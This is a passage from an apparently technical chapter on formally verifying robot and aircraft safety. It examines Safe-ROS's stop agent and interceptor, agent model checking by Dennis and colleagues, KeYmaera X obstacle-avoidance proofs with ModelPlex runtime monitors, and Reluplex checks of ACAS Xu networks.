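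They therefore add two programs. One, a BDI agent written in Gwendolen, runs outside ROS, reads the same laser scans and sends a stop signal when an obstacle is too close. The other, `cmd_vel_interceptor`, sits between `move_base` and the wheels and replaces velocity commands with zeros after a stop signal. The nuclear and chemical industries call this kind of protective component a safety instrumented function. It is also a runtime monitor, a program that checks a condition while the robot operates and intervenes when that condition fails.

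### One requirement in six forms

The agent enforces a single requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. Benjumea and colleagues carried this sentence through five further forms, slightly simplified here:

| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| English | When the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. |
| FRET | Whenever `too_close`, the agent shall eventually satisfy `stopped`. |
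| Temporal logic | □(too_close ⇒ ◇stopped) |
| Gwendolen plan | `+too_close : {True} ← stop_moving, +stopped` |
| AJPF property | □(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped) |
| Dafny contract | If `stop_requested` is true, the outgoing velocity is (0, 0, 0). |

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, translates requirements written in a restricted English into temporal logic. Each sentence has slots for scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response. An engineer can leave most of them empty, and FRET fills in defaults, such as "eventually" for timing. FRET also accepts deadlines, but AJPF (Agent Java Pathfinder, the version of Java Pathfinder for BDI programs) cannot express them. Benjumea and colleagues therefore dropped the timing word "immediately". They acknowledge this limitation and point to earlier work on vehicle platoons, which extracted an agent's code to check its timing.

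The English sentence rules out a robot that keeps rolling towards an obstacle it has detected. The formula requires only that the robot eventually stop, so a robot that stops an hour after hitting the obstacle satisfies it. No test could refute the formula, because however long the robot has been moving, it might still stop later.

The missing deadline matters a great deal at a distance of 5 cm. If the inspection robot had the same reaction time (0.2 seconds) and braking (2 metres per second squared) as the delivery robot in the first section, it could stop within 5 cm only at speeds of 0.2 metres per second or less. At 0.2 metres per second, it would travel 4 cm before braking and 1 cm while braking.

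The 5 cm figure appears only in the English sentence and in a line of Java code that adds `too_close` to the agent's perceptions if the smallest distance in the scan is below 0.05 metres. This line grounds the perception in sensor data, and neither AJPF nor Dafny checks it. A laser scanner measures distance from itself, so unless the function that extracts the smallest distance corrects for the scanner's position on the robot, the code tests for an obstacle within 5 cm of the scanner. By then, the edge of the robot may already have touched the obstacle.

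### What the model checker established

For the model check, Benjumea and colleagues replaced the laser data with a verification environment, a short program that sends the agent random perceptions. AJPF explored every random outcome and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

The Gwendolen plan makes this almost inevitable. The two steps in its body are `stop_moving`, which sends the stop signal, and `+stopped`, which adds the belief that the robot has stopped. The agent adds this belief without any report from the wheels. If a programmer deleted `stop_moving` by mistake, the agent would still believe it had stopped, and the property would still hold while the robot drove on. Nothing in the published program removes the belief, so after the first stop, the right-hand side of the property could stay true whatever the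 agent did about the next obstacle.

The verification environment may also make the check uninformative. The procedure that Benjumea and colleagues print for generating perceptions starts with an empty set and, depending on a random yes-or-no value, adds either `stopped` or nothing. It never adds `too_close`. The listing is an excerpt, so the full program may supply that belief elsewhere. If it does not, the property's condition is never true during the check, and an "if … then" statement whose condition never occurs counts as true. AJPF would then report success even for an agent with no plans. Dennis and colleagues explain this danger with their rescue robot. Without a model of incoming perceptions, they could only have checked what the robot does when it does not believe it sees a human.

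AJPF's own language can express a more informative property because it has an operator A for the agent's latest action. The formula □(B too_close ⇒ ◇A stop_moving) means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually gives the order to stop. This formula would fail if someone deleted the order. Proving that the robot actually stops would also require an assumption about the interceptor and the brakes. The belief `stopped` could come from a wheel sensor.

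### The node that overrides velocity commands

The stop signal is useful only if it takes priority over `move_base`. The interceptor is written in Python, and Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states a contract for each procedure, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always fulfils it. The model has one variable, `stop_requested`, which is false at the start, and two procedures:

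- When a message arrives from the agent, `stop_requested` takes the value of the message, true or false.
- When a velocity command arrives from `move_base`, the output is zero velocity if `stop_requested` is true. Otherwise the output is the command itself.

Dafny proved the contracts automatically, so the agent does have priority in the model. However, the model simplifies the messages. A ROS velocity command has six decimal numbers, three for linear movement and three for turning, whereas the model uses three integers. If the Python code set only the first three numbers to zero, the robot could keep turning and the proof would not reveal it.

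Benjumea and colleagues state the result more strongly than the model supports. They write that a stop request replaces "current and new velocity commands" with zeros, but in the model it only changes the variable, and the first zero goes out when `move_base` sends its next command. The delay is a fraction of a second as long as `move_base` is working properly. But if `move_base` has frozen, there is no next command, and the robot continues at its last speed unless the motor controller has its own timeout. A separate safety function should cover faults like a frozen planner.

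The model and the description also differ on how the robot starts moving again. According to the description, the interceptor resumes forwarding commands once it receives no new stop signals. In the model, only a message with the value false ends the stop. The published Java code only sends true. If the Python node works like the model and no other code sends false, the robot never moves again after its first stop.

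If the node instead works as described, Dafny has verified a different program, and the robot might restart too early. The agent's plan runs when the belief `too_close` arrives. While the obstacle stays where it is, no new belief arrives, so the agent sends no second signal. The interceptor could take the lack of a signal to mean the path is clear and let `move_base` drive on towards the same obstacle.

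The interceptor also forwards commands before it receives any signal from the agent, because `stop_requested` starts as false. If the agent has crashed or has not yet started, the robot drives without protection. As with the crashed camera in the first section, the closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false. A fail-safe design, the subject of the IEEE 7009 standard, could forward commands only while the agent keeps reporting that the way is clear. Proving the interceptor correct would then require a model with a clock, to determine how old the last report is.

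### Simulation and laboratory tests

Benjumea and colleagues tested the complete system in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using a model of a nuclear waste store. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting place. The agent had to stop the robot so often that the researchers changed the settings of `move_base` to keep its paths out of unsafe areas. The agent still intervened several times, which they take as evidence that such a safety system is effective and necessary.

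In the laboratory, a real robot drove among cones and barrels. The researchers moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions before a run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

These tests cover things the proofs leave out, such as real laser data, message delays and brakes. But Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the speeds or the stopping distances, so the results give no estimate of how often the system would fail. The laboratory result also covers only obstacles that the robot detected. Finding missed obstacles would require comparing the scans with independent measurements of the obstacles' positions.

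The simulated and laboratory tests took place in different surroundings, so their results cannot be compared run by run. To make this possible, the project proposal *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) describes a simulation of the laboratory in which a virtual robot would perform the same task as the real one. Corroborative verification means comparing the results of formal models, simulations and physical tests. A disagreement indicates that at least one of the results is wrong about the robot.

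### Shared parts and the choice of a safe state

Taylor and Benjumea, citing the UK nuclear regulator, state that safety systems must be physically separate and independent. The prototype does not fully meet this requirement because the agent and the navigation software run on the same computer and use the same LiDAR. Both also use the same processed scan, which a ROS node has flattened from three dimensions to two. If an overhanging pipe disappears in that step, `move_base` plans a path under it and the agent has no reason to stop the robot. The agent is partly independent because it is a Java program outside ROS, so a programming error in `move_base` does not affect it directly. Benjumea and colleagues regard full separation, with redundant sensors and a second computer, as a goal for later versions.

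The agent has one advantage over the navigation software. Its stop rule needs only the current distances, whereas `move_base` depends on a stored map, and Taylor and Benjumea consider it unlikely that a complete map of the site will be available in advance.

The rule assumes that standing still is a safe state, meaning one the robot may enter to avoid harm. Benjumea and colleagues point out that this depends on where the robot stops. A robot that halts near a hazard may be in danger or make the situation worse, and someone might have to enter the room to fetch it. They would like a later version to drive back to a door, using waypoints stored in the safety system. A proof for that version would need assumptions that the stop rule does not require, about where the robot is, whether the route is clear and whether the wheels still work.

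### The five steps behind the method

Safe-ROS builds on the methodology of Dennis and colleagues, which has five steps:

1. Program the agent and list everything it can receive and send.
2. Model check the agent while supplying all combinations of its possible inputs.
3. Write any assumptions about the environment as logical formulas, and use them to derive further properties.
4. If the agent changes, revise step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
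5. For a team, check each agent separately and combine the results by logic.

In Safe-ROS, Benjumea and colleagues describe the limits of sensing and braking in prose but do not turn them into formulas, so they do not carry out step 3. The three examples from Dennis and colleagues show what this step adds.

One example is a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many faults itself. It has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the agent switches to the other. The researchers verified, for example, that a satellite eventually believes it is holding its place in the middle of a line. They explicitly assumed that a request for a route always produces one, and that following a route always leads the satellite to believe it has arrived.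 With a third assumption, that the satellite's belief about being in the middle is correct, the result would also apply to its actual position.

Model checking found mistakes in software that the team had already tested in simulation, with an extra "gremlin" agent that inserted hardware failures, and in a physical test facility. The agent had no plan for some situations, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the agent had already aborted the manoeuvre, or a thruster that broke again after the agent had repaired it. These situations require events in quick succession, which testers rarely produce but model checking routinely covers.

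The rescue robots from the first section show that what can be proved about a belief depends on where it comes from. The first lifting robot provably comes to believe that the human is free, but only because it infers this from having moved some rubble. In a second version, the robot keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The researchers could no longer prove that it will believe the human is free, because that report might never come. They could prove only that it will eventually intend to free the human or already believe the human is free. The second robot is better, although the proof about it is weaker. The belief `stopped` in Safe-ROS is, like the first robot's belief, inferred from the robot's own action, which is why that property was so easy to prove.

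The third example, adaptive cruise control, combines a proof about an agent with a separate proof about physics. Loos, Platzer and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous movement, to prove that cars following certain rules never collide. The rules use a formula for a safe distance between two cars. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with additional aims, such as driving at the speed limit and obeying the UK Highway Code when overtaking. They then proved □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), meaning the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If the belief `safe` is correct, the agent follows this part of the rules proved to prevent collisions.

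The two proofs together do not guarantee that cars avoid collisions. The rules of Loos and colleagues require a moving car that is not at a safe distance to brake with at least a minimum force. The property that Dennis and colleagues checked forbids only acceleration, so a car that held its speed while too close would satisfy it. Their agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing that the distance is safe, but the guarantee would need a second property about that plan. A reader can find this gap by comparing the two sets of conditions, because both are written as formulas.

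### Is it enough to avoid what one believes to be unsafe?

Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify about an autonomous system's complex decisions is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They think of the agent as replacing a human pilot or operator, so they care whether it makes the same decisions a person would make with the same information. By this standard, an inspection robot that drives into a glass door has chosen correctly if its laser beam passed through the glass, because a person with only the scan would also have driven on.

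A false belief can make a verified choice harmful. Supplying all combinations of inputs to the model checker does not solve this. Those combinations include false reports but, as with the delivery robot, the checker cannot distinguish a false report from a true one, so it does not flag the resulting collision as a violation.

Dennis and colleagues reply that any guarantee about the real world depends on assumptions, which tend to be hidden in the code of a detailed model. If verifiers prove only what the agent does given its beliefs, they have to state every further assumption explicitly, and specialists can check each one with suitable tools. In the cruise-control example, suppose the program that calculates `safe` ignored the distance a car covers before it reacts. The proof about the agent would still be valid, and an engineer could find and correct the fault without verifying the agent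 again.

This is a good argument for dividing the work, and the satellite and cruise-control examples support it. But a stated assumption may still be false, and an assumption about a camera network is much harder to check than one about a laser scanner with a fixed threshold. Dennis and colleagues recognise this problem and hope to prove theorems with probabilities, for example that if sensor data is correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97 per cent of the time. Such a theorem would still be about the agent's beliefs. It would also have to account for repeated readings, because a sensor that is wrong in 2 per cent of independent readings has an 87 per cent chance of at least one error in a hundred.

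Whether the agent's choices are the "most crucial" thing to verify depends on where a system is likely to go wrong. The satellite agent had to choose between plans while faults, repairs and messages arrived in any order, and verification found errors in those choices. The Safe-ROS agent has only one plan. Almost all its possible failures involve the scan, the interceptor, the brakes or the place where the robot halts. Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose an agent because they had more complex behaviour in mind, such as the return to the door. An agent of this kind can also explain its choices.

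Complex agents are the hardest to verify. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fisher, who helped develop the methodology, says that high-level rules stay fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but that the proof methods do not scale so well. He therefore wants to keep the agent as small as possible and leave planning to separate modules, whose proposals the agent accepts or rejects. Deadlines and probabilities are also difficult to add, he explains, because a requirement such as "the robot replies within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80 per cent" already combines two kinds of logic. Adding the robot's beliefs and intentions leads to combinations that researchers have hardly studied.

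In the satellite example, verification time rose quickly when thrusters could fail. With no possible thruster failures, AJPF examined 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, it examined 16,609 states in 1 hour and 19 minutes, and it proved only that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The researchers also wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position despite a repairable fault. With three thrusters that could fail, this calculation was too large to finish in reasonable time, so they allowed only one to fail.

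## A ground robot: proving that it stops before it hits something

The proof about the Safe-ROS agent covers its beliefs, but not its brakes, the delay before they act or the movement of the obstacle. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have proved world-level guarantees that cover all three. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) models a wheeled robot among moving obstacles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) adds models of a robot with a limited field of vision and of one that does not know its exact speed. The proofs use KeYmaera, the theorem prover behind the cruise-control proof in the previous section, and its successor KeYmaera X.

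The modelled robot follows a version of the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method for avoiding obstacles. At each decision, the robot considers pairs of forward speed and turning rate, discards any that would leave it unable to stop before the nearest obstacle, and picks the most useful of the rest. The safety proofs concern only the discarding step, so they hold however the robot chooses among the remaining pairs.

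### Programs that include physical motion

A robot's software makes decisions at separate moments, for example ten times a second, but the robot moves continuously in between. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. Mitsch and colleagues describe it with a hybrid program, which contains both ordinary instructions and differential equations (equations for how fast a quantity changes).

| Statement | Effect |
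|---|---|
| `x := θ` | Set x to the value of θ. |
| `x := *` | Set x to any number at all. |
| `?Q` | Continue only if Q is true. |
| `α; β` | Run α, then β. |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β. |
| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times. |
| `x′ = θ & Q` | Let x change at the rate θ for any length of time during which Q holds. |

For a robot that drives straight ahead, with position x, speed v and acceleration a, the model comes down to one line:

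`( (a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

In each cycle the robot has three options. It may always brake with full force b. If it is standing still, it may stay where it is. It may accelerate at its maximum rate A only if the condition `safe` holds. The robot then moves for some time. The constraint v ≥ 0 prevents braking from turning into reversing, and t ≤ ε ensures that the controller runs again after at most ε seconds. Without this limit the controller might never run again, and the robot would not be safe.

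The published models are two-dimensional. The robot drives along arcs, and a moving obstacle may switch to any direction and any speed up to a maximum V at any decision. This is an over-approximation because people cannot change direction that abruptly, like the random perceptions that Dennis and colleagues fed to their agents.

The theorem for fixed obstacles has the form

start → [robot] (distance > 0)

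The box around a program means "after every run of". A run can end at any moment, even halfway through a movement, so the theorem covers every moment of the drive. The starting condition is that the robot is standing still and not touching anything.

### The invariant

The program can repeat its cycle any number of times, and nobody can check every possible number separately. The proof therefore uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each cycle preserves. For fixed obstacles the invariant is

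distance > v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs to brake from speed v to a standstill. KeYmaera X has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that one cycle preserves it, and that it implies distance > 0. The first and last parts are easy, since v is 0 at the start and v²/(2b) is never negative.

The middle part of the proof must show that each of the robot's three options preserves the invariant. Standing still changes nothing. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it covers vt − bt²/2. Its speed is then v − bt, so it still needs (v − bt)²/(2b) to stop, which equals v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2). The available and required distances have shrunk by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. Accelerating reduces the available distance and increases the required one, so the robot may accelerate only if `safe` guarantees enough room for a whole cycle.

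Finding the invariant is the main human contribution. For the theorem about fixed obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues wrote 12 lines of hints, from which KeYmaera X produced 30,355 proof steps in 89 seconds. It spent most of that time on formulas about real numbers, which it passes to external solvers that the user has to trust. The robot's speed, brakes and delay are symbols in the theorem, so one proof covers all their values.

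### The distance to a fixed obstacle

The condition `safe` has to allow for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for a full cycle of ε seconds and only then begins to brake. During the cycle it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes

(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Adding the two distances gives the published condition:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

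Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and decides every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.25 metres to brake from its current speed. If it accelerates for one cycle, it travels 0.105 metres during that cycle and needs an extra 0.0525 metres to brake from the higher speed. So it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 0.41 metres away.

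The original dynamic window algorithm considers only the braking distance, which is 0.25 metres here. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it neglects the robot's reaction time, and their proof shows how much extra distance the robot needs. A faster controller reduces this extra distance. An earlier version of the article, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), lists a minimum distance of 0.33 metres for the same robot with a cycle of 0.05 seconds. Mitsch and colleagues also rearrange the formula to find the highest permissible speed for a given distance. For this robot it is 2.08 metres per second with 1.25 metres of room in a corridor, and 0.85 metres per second with 0.25 metres of room in a doorway.

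The derivation assumes that the robot drives in a straight line, but the proof shows that the same distance is sufficient on any arc, because the robot always stays within a square around its last position. The size of the square depends on the robot's speed and acceleration. Squares also simplify the arithmetic, but they require the robot to keep up to 1.41 times the necessary distance from an obstacle that lies diagonally to the axes. The models treat the robot as a point and enlarge the obstacles to compensate, so a real robot has to subtract its own size from any distance that a scanner in its middle measures.

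### The distance to a moving obstacle

If the obstacle can move, it may approach for as long as the robot is still moving. The robot needs ε seconds until its next decision and (v + Aε)/b seconds to brake, and in that time the obstacle covers up to V(ε + (v + Aε)/b). Mitsch and colleagues add this to the condition for fixed obstacles and rearrange:

distance > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

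For the robot in the example, the time to stop is 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.975 metres in that time, so the required distance rises from 0.41 to 1.38 metres. Most of that distance is now due to the person's movement. Better brakes reduce it by shortening both the robot's path and the time in which the person approaches.

The formulas also apply to a fixed threshold of 5 cm, like the one in Safe-ROS. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared with no delay can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below √(2 × 2 × 0.05), or about 0.45 metres per second. If a person might be walking towards the robot, 5 cm is not enough at any speed. With the delay and acceleration of the example, even a robot at rest is allowed to start moving only if the person is more than 23 cm away.

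The condition assumes that the robot chooses only between full acceleration and full braking, so the robot brakes hard where it could have kept its speed. In a refined model, the robot may choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and a replaces A in the formula. At 1 metre per second, the robot may then hold its speed if the walking person is at least 1.25 metres away. Mitsch and colleagues use a separate formula for braking that would stop the robot before the cycle ends.

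Each of these models contains a single obstacle in an arbitrary position, so the software on a real robot has to apply the test to the nearest obstacle or to all of them. Another theorem covers any number of obstacles, each with its own maximum speed, but Mitsch and colleagues could prove it only in the older KeYmaera because KeYmaera X did not yet support the necessary logic.

### What "safe" means when others can move

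No robot can prevent every collision with freely moving obstacles, because someone can always run into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore aim to rule out collisions that are the robot's fault, and they distinguish several notions of safety.

| Notion | Assumptions about obstacles | Who may be moving at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move. | Nobody, because there is no contact. |
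| Passive safety | Their speed is at most V. | The obstacle. The robot is standing still. |
| Passive friendly safety | Their speed is at most V, they react within τ seconds, and they can brake with at least force bₒ. | An obstacle that had room to stop and did not. The robot is standing still. |

Static safety assumes that nothing but the robot moves. It is therefore a strong guarantee in a sealed store, but it guarantees nothing about people in a corridor, where that assumption is false.

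Passive safety, the example from the first section, means that the robot never touches a person while moving. It requires little knowledge about obstacles, and it makes impacts weaker because the robot is standing still. If everything that moves in a building obeys passive safety, no collisions happen. But Mitsch and colleagues themselves point out that the robot may "go kamikaze" and stop where an approaching obstacle can no longer avoid it. For example, a delivery robot could leave a side room and stop right in front of a cyclist, and the theorem would still hold. Passive safety is a reasonable minimum for a slow, light robot among attentive adults, but it is not enough to call a heavy robot safe if it can block somebody's path.

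Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop as well. This adds V²/(2bₒ) to the required distance for the obstacle's braking and τV for its reaction time. If the walking person needs one second to react and can slow down at 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows from 1.38 to 3.26 metres. The proof shows that the robot always keeps this distance while it moves, and that an obstacle with this much room can stop in a straight line.

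The second half establishes only that the obstacle can stop. A person reading a phone may take longer than τ to react, and a trolley rolling down a ramp has no brakes. Passive friendly safety still comes closest to what people expect of a robot in a shared corridor, provided that τ and bₒ fit the slowest people there rather than the average. None of these notions measures harm. The robot violates passive safety whether it touches someone at walking pace or at a crawl, but not if someone trips over it while it is parked.

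A robot that never moves satisfies all three. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that a robot can meet their conditions and still reach a waypoint or cross an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that the crossing obstacle maintains a minimum speed, because an obstacle that stopped in the intersection could block the robot forever.

### Errors with a known limit

The results so far assume that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and that its brakes work as specified. Mitsch and colleagues also prove passive safety for robots with errors in measurement or braking, provided that each error stays within a known limit. The proof makes no assumption about how likely an error is. The last column below shows the required distance to the walking person when the robot measures its speed as 1 metre per second.

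| Error | Change to the formula | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.38 m |
| Position is off by up to Δp | Add Δp | Δp = 0.1 m | 1.48 m |
| Speed is off by up to Δv | Replace v with the measured speed plus Δv | Δv = 0.1 m/s | 1.53 m |
| Brakes deliver only a fraction Δa of their force | Replace b with b·Δa | Δa = 0.5 | 2.51 m |

The brakes matter most in this example because, in the worst case, the robot accelerates at full force on a dry floor and then brakes on a wet one. An error in the obstacle's position doesn't require a new theorem, because the engineer can enlarge the obstacle in the model by the size of the error.

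Errors in position or speed have a limit because the sensor measures roughly the right value, but when the robot misses an obstacle entirely, there is no value to correct. Suppose the scanner does not detect a glass door one metre ahead, and the nearest thing it does detect is a wall six metres away. The controller then applies the formula to the wall. Treating this as a position error would require a limit of five metres, and in general a limit equal to the sensor's full range. A robot that subtracted the full range from every distance would never measure one large enough to allow it to move.

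Mitsch and colleagues address unseen obstacles with another notion of safety, passive orientation safety. The robot is responsible only for obstacles it can observe, so the theorem does not cover collisions with obstacles it did not observe. The robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it observed when it chose its path. This suits traffic in lanes, where drivers are responsible for what is ahead of them but not for being hit from behind.

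The model represents this with a variable, Visible, which can take any value regardless of where the obstacle is. An undetected glass door straight ahead therefore counts as invisible, just like a car approaching from behind. If the robot drives into the door while still inside the area it observed, the theorem holds and the robot has met the theorem's definition of safety.

Real sensor errors often have no strict limit either, though large ones are rare. Mitsch and colleagues suggest deriving a limit from a probability distribution, for example by setting V to the mean obstacle speed plus two standard deviations. The guarantee then becomes a probability of safety. If walking speeds were normally distributed, about one person in 44 would be faster than this V. For a learned component, even this kind of distribution is hard to obtain, as a later section on a camera network for aircraft shows.

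### Runtime monitors derived from the proof

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that these proofs cover a physical robot only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives a runtime monitor from the verified model to check whether the robot's behaviour still fits that model while it drives.

The monitor compares two successive sets of measurements and tests whether any run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes this as

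⟨α⟩ (x⁺ = x)

Here α is one cycle of the model, x⁺ stands for the newly measured values, and the angle brackets mean "after at least one run of". Evaluating this formula directly would be too slow on a moving robot, because the model contains free choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore uses a proof to transform it beforehand into a formula with only arithmetic and comparisons. A theorem about ModelPlex guarantees that the resulting formula preserves the safety of the verified model.

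Mitsch and colleagues print one such monitor for the robot among moving obstacles. It checks the controller's decisions before they take effect, and it accepts a decision if the measured speed of the obstacle is at most V and one of the following applies:

- The controller brakes with full force and leaves its steering unchanged.
- The robot is standing still, and the controller orders neither acceleration nor turning.
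- The controller orders full acceleration on a curve that fits the current speed, and the distance formula holds.

With this monitor, the robot can use any planning software, even if nobody has verified it. An engineer could also let a neural network propose the movements, since the monitor would test them in the same way. The Safe-ROS interceptor has a similar role, but its programmers wrote its rule by hand. An older design called Simplex also uses monitors to guard an unverified controller. According to the *Overview*, ModelPlex's monitors differ because they come with a proof and check compliance with the whole model, including its physics.

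A monitor accepts only behavior that its model allows. The printed monitor comes from the model with only full acceleration and full braking, so it would reject gentle acceleration however far away the obstacle was. To allow gentle acceleration, an engineer would need to derive a new monitor from the refined model.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) extends this line of work to road vehicles by applying KeYmaera X to the controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The paper models the vehicle's motion with a differential equation and assumes that the control signal stays constant while the equation runs.

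### After a violation

When a monitor finds a mismatch, it triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping the robot or cutting its power. Mitsch and colleagues write that the monitors do this early enough for the robot to stop in time. This is true if the controller is at fault. Suppose the planner tells the robot to accelerate when it is 1.2 metres from a person, but the example requires at least 1.38 metres. The monitor blocks the command and the robot brakes instead. The world still matches the model, and the proof covers braking from this state.

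If the surroundings break an assumption, the monitor can detect this only afterwards. Suppose the robot accelerates at a distance of 1.40 metres, as the formula allows, and just afterwards the person starts running towards it at 3 metres per second. At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, the monitor detects that the person is moving faster than V, and the robot brakes with full force. The two are now about one metre apart. They touch roughly a quarter of a second later, with the robot still moving at 0.58 metres per second, so even passive safety fails. The robot would have stopped in time if the initial distance had been at least 2.36 metres. The monitor still reduces the robot's speed at impact by almost half, but this reduction is not guaranteed.

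Once the robot has stopped without touching anything, it again satisfies the theorem's starting condition. The proof holds for all values of V and b, so the robot can set off again with a higher V, or with a lower b if its wheels slipped, and the guarantee applies to the new values. An engineer can store a second, more cautious set of parameters in advance. With these, the robot will drive more slowly and stop more often.

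A monitor can only compare measurements with the model, so it does not detect an obstacle that the sensors miss. As the robot approaches the undetected glass door, its position and speed change exactly as the model predicts, and the wall behind the door gets closer at the expected rate. The first measurement that contradicts the model is the sudden loss of speed when the robot hits the glass.

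## ACAS Xu: verifying a small collision-avoidance network

A runtime monitor like the ground robot's lets an engineer leave a neural network unverified, but some networks are small enough to verify directly. The best-studied example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder.

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give advice for all the situations between the table's entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot show that the networks have no faults in those situations.

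Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of 45 such networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

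A network of this kind has only 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Just as important, its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a situation with inequalities. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

- 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians, where 0 is straight ahead
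- intruder's heading ≥ 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is head-on
- own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

### Splitting cases and bounding outputs

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. ReLU is therefore linear on either side of zero. Once we fix which side of zero each unit's sum is on, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether the property can fail. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of sides, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

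Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network that has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, −x)  y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x is the sideways position of an obstacle, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right), and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. We can prove it by splitting the range of x into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

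A solver can also try to bound the output without splitting. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which no x can cause. Bounds that depend on x are tighter. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting.

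Case splitting also finds errors. Katz and colleagues remark that this network's output always equals its input. The case x < 0 refutes this, since x = −0.5 gives y = 0.5. The network computes the absolute value. (Their own calculation uses only inputs from 0 to 1, where the remark is correct.)

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the value of each unit before and after the ReLU as two separate variables, temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the bounds on other units, and splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows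 exponentially with the number of units.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Six of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
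| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

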